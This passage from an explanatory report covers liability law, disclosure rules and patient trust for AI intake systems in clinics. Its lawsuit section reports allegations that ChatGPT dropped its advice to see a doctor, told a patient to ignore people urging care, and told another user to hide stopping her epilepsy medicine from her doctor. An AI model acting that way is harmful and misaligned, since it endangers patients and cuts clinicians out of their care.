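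This reply is convincing when the clinician has read the report and disagreed, because they had both the warning and the patient in front of them. It is weaker when the clinician did not read the report in a clinic that allows ten minutes per visit, and weakest when the AI never asked the relevant question or recorded a false answer. A clinic can reduce the unfairness by agreeing in writing to defend staff who followed its procedure.

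### The law in the United States

The FDA regulates software as a medical device unless an exception applies. The most important exception for intake is the one for software that supports clinicians' decisions. In the guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, the FDA explains the four conditions such software must meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
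2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms and individual test results.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

An intake report that gives the clinician a list of possible diagnoses can meet all four criteria. One of the FDA's examples is software that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a clinician to revise and finalise. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules even if such software names only one diagnosis, provided the alternatives are highly improbable.

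Software that shows recommendations to patients is a medical device. This includes AI that acts alone and AI that shows its diagnoses to both the patient and the clinician, although the FDA leaves some patient software unregulated under other policies.

Urgent alerts can also make the software a device. The FDA gives the example of a program that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional. The FDA reasons that people with little time are more likely to accept the software's suggestions. Software that alerts a nurse that the 52-year-old may have a clot would probably count as a device. A supplier could avoid the device rules by leaving out the alert, but that would make the product more dangerous for the patient. A clinic should therefore ask its supplier which features it has removed to avoid regulation.

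The fourth condition may be difficult for language models to meet. The FDA recommends describing the data behind the software and the studies that tested it, and showing the clinician any missing information, which would help with unasked questions. But few suppliers that build on another company's model can describe everything it learned from. The guidance is not binding, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics of the 2022 version thought its conditions went beyond the statute. Staying outside the FDA's rules doesn't protect anyone from a lawsuit.

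States are adding their own rules. Since September 2025, Texas has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they stay within their licence and review the records the AI creates. California bars AI products from suggesting that a licensed professional is providing the care. The law firm ArentFox Schiff advises providers to check whether their tools diagnose, recommend treatment or produce personalised health plans, because recent laws in states including Delaware and Tennessee may apply to them.

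Etkin and Joralemon wrote in June 2026 that Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect later that month, on the 30th. They say it requires organisations that use AI in important health care decisions to take reasonable care against discrimination. That could help a patient whose symptoms the AI underrates because of her race, but not one whose clot it misses for reasons unrelated to discrimination. DelMonico (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, writes that the new laws generally add duties for hospitals and developers, while traditional malpractice rules still place responsibility on physicians.

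### The law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, which the 1985 directive did not clearly do. A system a clinic already uses generally stays under the old rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product. Member states have to put the directive into national law, so details will vary.

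*Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* describes the 2022 proposal as removing the need to prove a specific algorithmic defect. Under the final directive, the patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that her claim is likely to be right. The maker can then try to rebut the presumption.

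This could be decisive for the woman whose AI never asked about her calf, since she cannot find out on her own why the model skipped the question. The company that supplied the underlying model may be liable as the maker of a component. A clinic can also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the system outside the original maker's control, which is another reason to be cautious about retraining a model on the clinic's own conversations. No contract can exclude the patient's rights under the directive.

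The EU's AI Act regulates safety before anyone is hurt. It classes software for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, along with AI in medical devices that need certification by an outside body. Makers must manage risks, keep technical records and design for human oversight. Clinics must assign that oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these rules to emergency triage from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a clinic should ask its supplier to confirm in writing which date applies.

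The United Kingdom has no equivalent of either law. In negligence cases, English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted as the clinician did and whether their reasons are logical. A doctor who rejects the AI's advice for good reasons can therefore win even if most colleagues would have followed it. NHS hospitals and general practices in England have state-backed cover for clinical negligence, so a patient's compensation seldom depends on the individual doctor's ability to pay.

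A claim against the maker is less certain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes liability without fault for defective products, but it defines a product as goods or electricity, and it's unclear whether software on its own counts. The Law Commission, which advises on reform, has been reviewing the Act. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, an older article on the UK and Ireland, found courts reluctant to hold developers liable and more inclined to hold whoever made the final decision responsible. That approach doesn't work when the NHS App tool sends someone to a pharmacy without a clinician's review. The patient would probably have to argue that the health service set up or supervised the tool negligently.

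### Cases before the courts

The pending case most like the invented patient's also involves a pulmonary embolism. In July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Winters alleges that ChatGPT-4o diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and assured him that dizziness and a tender groin were not serious. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT advised him to stay "recliner-bound" until he had experienced at least 8 to 10 more episodes. A couple of weeks later he had a massive embolism, which he survived. ArentFox Schiff report that his doctors attributed it to prolonged immobility.

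Winters brings eight claims, including defective design, failure to warn and practising medicine without a licence. He wants damages and a pause to ChatGPT Health, among other things. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*, the case has been described as the first known suit seeking to hold a general-purpose chatbot liable for bad medical advice.

OpenAI has responded publicly that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026). The court may have to decide how much weight that statement carries if ChatGPT behaves differently. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* describes Winters' allegation that the chatbot first told him to see a physician, but later dropped this advice and encouraged him to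 ignore friends and family who urged him to get care. He will have to prove this, and also that he would otherwise have seen a doctor in time.

Other suits concern medicines and drugs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* covers a wrongful-death claim over a student who allegedly received personalised dosing advice. In *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor"), Gueta (2026) reports that the parents of a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle claim ChatGPT gave her a plan for stopping her epilepsy medicine and told her to hide it from her doctor.

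The closest thing to a precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using a companion chatbot. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida ruled that a chatbot can count as a product in a claim for defective design, despite the disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

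None of these suits involves a clinic's own intake system, and no court appears to have ruled on a diagnosis that such a system missed. That kind of case would differ from Winters' because a clinician would have seen the patient after the chatbot session. The maker would then argue that the clinician should have caught the mistake, and the clinician would argue that the software had hidden it.

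## Disclosure, consent and trust

The patient has to decide whether to answer the AI's questions. She may assume that a nurse is typing the replies, or that someone at the clinic is watching and will call if her answers sound serious. If no one is watching, she could wait at home for a call with an untreated blood clot.

### What to tell a patient before the interview

The patient needs to know that she is talking to an AI, who will read her answers and when, what happens to the data, whether refusing will cost her time or access, and what to do if she gets worse. For the 52-year-old, a clinic could write:

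> **If you faint, have chest pain, cough up blood or find it much harder to breathe, call an ambulance. Don't finish this chat first.** You will be chatting with an AI program, not a person. It will ask about your symptoms, then send your doctor a summary and a list of possible causes. Your doctor will read them on the day of your appointment. Some answers alert a nurse, but only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. At other times nobody sees what you write. We keep the chat in your medical record. The software company deletes its copy after 30 days and does not use it to train AI. You can answer a nurse's questions by phone instead and keep the same appointment.

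This takes about half a minute to read. The clinic has to be able to keep every promise in it, and some are harder to keep than they look. "Your doctor will read them" would have been untrue for some patients in the Boston clinic study. The 30 days is an example, and the real figure depends on the supplier's contract.

Telling a patient about the AI isn't enough to get her consent, because she can only consent if she has a reasonable alternative. For a woman who is short of breath, an appointment three weeks later isn't a reasonable alternative. If the clinic can't offer the same appointment without the AI, it should tell her how much longer she would wait. It should also check how long patients who refuse actually wait.

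### What the law requires

Since January 2025, California has required clinics that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health to include a disclaimer and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must stay on screen throughout a chat and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030*. Messages about appointments, bills and other administrative matters are exempt.

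The law also exempts messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed. A message that a physician approves in a system like g-AMIE would need no disclaimer, but the interview before it would need one. The law doesn't specify whether the review has to come before the patient sees the message, which matters for a service like Mo, where patients may see a reply before a doctor has checked it. Approving a message without reading it doesn't meet the condition, but a patient who sees no disclaimer can't tell whether the clinician read the message.

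None of this covers a list of diagnoses that only the doctor sees. California's Medical Practice Act doesn't require doctors to tell patients that they use AI either, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). Texas, by contrast, has required practitioners since September 2025 to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, including for recommendations based on a patient's records, as Pierce reports in *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires a clear and conspicuous disclosure when care is first provided, with limited exceptions for emergencies (AGG, *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*).

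Other states have narrower rules. Louisiana and Rhode Island require providers to notify patients when AI records or documents a visit, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Maine requires therapists to get consent before AI records or transcribes a session. They must explain in writing what the tool is for and how the data will be stored, retained, used for training and deleted. An intake service could cover the same points in its own notice. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before the version that Etkin and Joralemon described could take effect. The new law largely exempts health care providers covered by the federal privacy rules and generally lets other organisations give notice on a public website.

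California has also extended its confidentiality rules. *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that the governor has signed AB 1979. The July 2026 version of the bill required companies that offer health chatbots to consumers to follow the same medical confidentiality law as health care providers.

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of systems that talk to people to design them so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. EU data protection law requires a clinic to tell patients who receives their data and how long it keeps that data, and the United Kingdom has kept these duties.

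A clinic that works in several places could give every patient the full notice, including the sentence about the list of possible causes. Many patients can read their records online, so they may find the list there anyway.

### What patients tell a machine and what they hold back

People often admit embarrassing things more readily to a computer. In a 1998 study, Charles Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,690 American males aged 15 to 19 to answer questions on paper or on a computer that read the questions aloud through headphones. Reports of sex between males and of injecting drugs were at least three times as common on the computer. In a 2014 study, Gale Lucas and colleagues had 239 adults talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed the interviewer was automated were less afraid to disclose things about themselves than those who believed a person was controlling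 it.

Both experiments are older than language models, and neither tested intake at a clinic. The evidence on how much detail people give a chatbot is mixed. *Acceptance of Medical History-Taking Supported by Artificial Intelligence and Chatbots* (Haug, Currle and Weber, 2026) cites usability studies in German-speaking countries in which chatbots encouraged fuller answers. But in the experiment that Mishra describes, people gave less detail when they expected an AI to read it. These results may be compatible, because a person can feel less ashamed in front of a machine and still make less effort to explain a headache to it. An intake AI should therefore ask directly about sensitive matters and follow up on short answers to ordinary questions.

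Suppose the 52-year-old takes oestrogen tablets she bought online for menopausal symptoms and hasn't told her doctor. The tablets make clots more likely. She might admit taking them to a program that asks about medicines bought without a prescription, but she knows from the notice that her doctor will read her answer, which could make her hesitate again. The clinic mustn't hide that the doctor will read it to get a fuller history. It could instead let her reply "I'd rather talk about this in person" and show the doctor that she chose that reply.

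Where patients give their history can also affect how much they disclose. A patient whose partner reads her phone may be more open on a tablet at the clinic, while another may find a crowded waiting room less private than her kitchen. The clinic should let patients choose between its tablet and their own device, and let them delete the chat from their own device.

### Trust in the AI, the clinician and the clinic

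A patient can think the AI asks sensible questions, doubt that her doctor has read the answers, and worry that the clinic will share them. A single question about whether she "trusts AI in health care" would mix up these three opinions. The Boston patients, for example, became more positive about AI even though many were not sure it would keep their information confidential.

A patient needs different evidence to decide whether to trust the AI, the clinician and the clinic. For the AI, the main evidence is how often it misses something important in similar patients. For the clinician, it is whether they examine the patient and can explain their decision. For the clinic, it is whether it tested the software, protects the data and takes responsibility for mistakes. Du, Paluch and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, observed one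 patient using GPT-4 for self-diagnosis while a doctor assessed the answers. They link trust in doctors partly to certification, professional rules and institutional accountability. A chatbot has no professional licence, so a patient who trusts a clinic's chatbot may really be trusting the clinic.

#### How willing people are

Haug and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 German-speaking adults aged 18 to 74 in November 2024 and a different 1,000 a year later. In 2025, 64% could imagine well or very well using a chatbot to give their history at a doctor's practice, and 59% could imagine doing so at home. Almost a quarter were reluctant or unwilling to use one at home. The researchers suggest that home use was less popular because patients need their own device and have no staff to ask.

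Practicality was the strongest predictor of willingness to use the chatbot. People worried about both data protection and data security. In the 2025 data, after the researchers adjusted for other opinions, only worry about security was linked to lower willingness, and only weakly. Respondents were also more willing if they thought medical staff would welcome the chatbot, so a receptionist who apologises for it may put patients off.

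These answers concern an imagined chatbot, and people don't always do what they say they would. Three quarters of respondents wanted their chatbot history stored in their electronic health record, yet few Germans actively use that record. The survey was online and excluded people over 75. About 40% of Germans aged 76 to 90 are offline, so enthusiasm is likely to be below 64% in a practice with many elderly patients.

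#### What happens when doctors mention AI

People who are willing to use a chatbot may still not like their doctor using AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed invented advertisements for family doctors to 1,276 American adults. The advertisements differed only in their statements about AI, and each participant was randomly assigned one version. Participants rated the doctors from 1 to 5.

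| AI use in the advertisement | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willing to make an appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| For administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| For diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| For treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating, even when the doctor used it only for paperwork. The drops were small, at most about half a point, and did not differ significantly between the three kinds of AI use.

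*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with 1,030 Americans, which compared doctors who advertised that they use AI with doctors who advertised that they never do. Participants again saw the AI users as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to follow their treatment plans. Every advertisement mentioned AI, so some of the gap may exist because promising never to use it improved people's view of a doctor.

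The penalty was larger among people under 45, although younger adults use chatbots for health more than older ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. They suggest that people who know AI better may also know more about its faults. A clinic shouldn't assume that only its older patients need an explanation.

In *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* (2024), Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues gave 398 Dutch hospital patients a story in which a doctor recommended treatment with or without support from an AI. Trust was high either way, and the overall differences were not significant. In the story about a premature baby with a possible blood infection, women rated the doctor who used AI as less competent and less honest, while men did not. The data are from 2019. Each group had only about 100 people, so the study could have missed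 a small loss of trust.

Past experience of care seems to matter too. In focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said that AI would not change their opinion of their own doctor, and those who had known their doctor a long time relied on that relationship. Someone who has never met the doctor, or whom doctors have dismissed before, has no such relationship. In the German survey, by contrast, having used digital history forms before did not significantly change how much the expected effort affected people's willingness.

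A patient who reads little English may tap "I agree" without knowing that nobody will see her answers overnight. The German survey covered German speakers, so its 64% figure doesn't show how other patients would respond. A clinic should translate the notice, offer it as a recording, and give the phone number of someone who speaks the patient's language.

#### Whether to mention AI at all

These ratings could tempt a clinic not to disclose its use of AI where the law allows. Patients disagree about whether they need to know. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one man compared his doctor to a plumber whose tools he wouldn't ask about. Another wanted to know because AI might have influenced the doctor's opinion.

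The plumber comparison works better for a scanner than for an interview, where the patient talks to the tool. *Generative AI as Third Agent* mentions a patient who was disappointed to learn that she had been talking to a chatbot rather than a human provider. It also cites a study outside medicine in which people judged a conversation partner less cooperative if they suspected that AI had written the replies, and more cooperative if they didn't know about the AI. Not telling patients about the AI may therefore raise their trust, but only as long as they don't find out.

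#### Why more trust isn't always better

Suppose an AI gives the right advice to 80 of 100 patients. At one clinic, the patients follow all of its advice. At another, they follow 72 of the 80 right answers and 5 of the 20 wrong ones. A survey would find more trust at the first clinic, but 20 of its patients act on wrong advice. At the second clinic, 5 patients act on wrong advice and 8 ignore right advice, a total of 13 bad decisions. The second clinic does better unless ignoring right advice is nearly twice as harmful as following wrong advice.

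AI can also raise people's confidence while making them less accurate. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked difficult questions, chosen so that the AI's answers were wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined to answer. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy helped only partly. The questions were not about the participants' own health, and a real intake AI is right much more often. But the same thing could happen to a patient who would otherwise have told her doctor she had no idea what was wrong.

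Clinics should be cautious about signals that raise trust regardless of quality. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare’s AI problem isn’t technology, it’s trust* reports that visible oversight by physicians helps build trust in medical AI. That trust is deserved only if the oversight is careful. It would be more useful to tell patients what the AI can't do, such as feel a leg, and what the clinic has found when checking the AI's work.

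### When the clinician disagrees with the AI's list in front of the patient

If the patient and the doctor have both seen the AI's list of suggested diagnoses, the patient may learn that the doctor disagrees with it. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 American adults to imagine having a scan for lung cancer and gave each person one of four results. The cautious option was an immediate further scan, and the alternative was to repeat the first scan in six months.

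| Result | Agreement with the radiologist (1–6) | Would follow the radiologist's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 4.57 | 63% |
| AI and radiologist agree | 4.55 | 63% |
| Radiologist wants more testing than the AI | 4.63 | 64% |
| Radiologist wants less testing than the AI | 4.01 | 48% |

Participants in the study objected to a radiologist disagreeing with the AI only when the radiologist was less cautious, and they then also rated the radiologist as a worse provider. Those who generally prefer more medical care objected most. The participants were reading about a hypothetical scan, and the study didn't compare ways of explaining the disagreement.

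This makes the 52-year-old's visit fairly easy if the list on her phone starts with chest infection but the doctor finds the tender calf and wants a scan. The doctor can say, "The program only had your answers. I've examined your leg, and that changes what I'm worried about." Patients who prefer to avoid tests may still need persuading.

In the harder version, the AI lists a clot first and suggests an immediate scan. The doctor confirms that the calf is swollen and tender, but also finds a fever and crackles in one lung, and thinks an infection is more likely. With a Wells score of 3, the patient needs a D-dimer test before any scan, so the doctor is now recommending less than the AI did.

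The doctor could choose not to tell the patient about the AI's list of suggested diagnoses. *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the best argument for this. Its 135 participants had an online stress-management session with "Dr. Alex", a language model playing a human doctor, who then offered to consult an AI assistant. When the assistant disagreed with the doctor's recommendation, participants saw more medical uncertainty, which reduced their trust in the doctor. When it agreed, they found the recommendation more credible but the doctor lazier.

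The experiment was small, had no human doctor in it, and concerned stress rather than a dangerous diagnosis. The loss of trust may also be reasonable, because disagreement can be a sign that the diagnosis is uncertain. In any case, silence won't work with a woman who has read "blood clot" on her own phone, because she would have to guess whether the doctor had seen it.

A second possibility is to hint. In Tutella's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (2026), a Penn State news article about the experiment, Chen suggests that a doctor could mention that a tool has highlighted some points to explore together. S. Shyam Sundar, another researcher on the experiment, recommends drawing attention to the disagreement and explaining possible reasons for it. The experiment tested neither approach. A hint could work when only the doctor has seen the list, but it would seem evasive here.

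The doctor could also give in and order the scan. Madanay's results suggest that this would please many patients, but it would expose this patient to radiation she may not need. If doctors always give in when the AI is more cautious, their own examination can only add tests.

Another option is to ask a colleague. Pozzi (2026) describes a "rule of disagreement" proposed by Kempt and Nagel, who treat the AI as a second opinion and want another human to look at the case when the AI and the doctor disagree. This is sensible for a scan that two radiologists can read, but a colleague may not be free during a ten-minute appointment. For a suspected clot, the blood test is better because it adds new information.

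Open explanation, followed by the test, therefore fits this case best, although the argument for it rests more on reasoning than on trials. The doctor could say:

> "The program listed a blood clot first, and your calf is a good reason to take that seriously. I think an infection is more likely, because you have a fever and I can hear it in one lung. We'll do a blood test now. If it's normal, a clot is very unlikely. If it's raised, you'll have the scan today."

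This tells her what the AI got right, what the doctor found that the AI couldn't, and which result would change the plan. It takes less than half a minute. If she still wants the scan immediately, the doctor should ask what worries her before refusing, because she may mention the oestrogen tablets.
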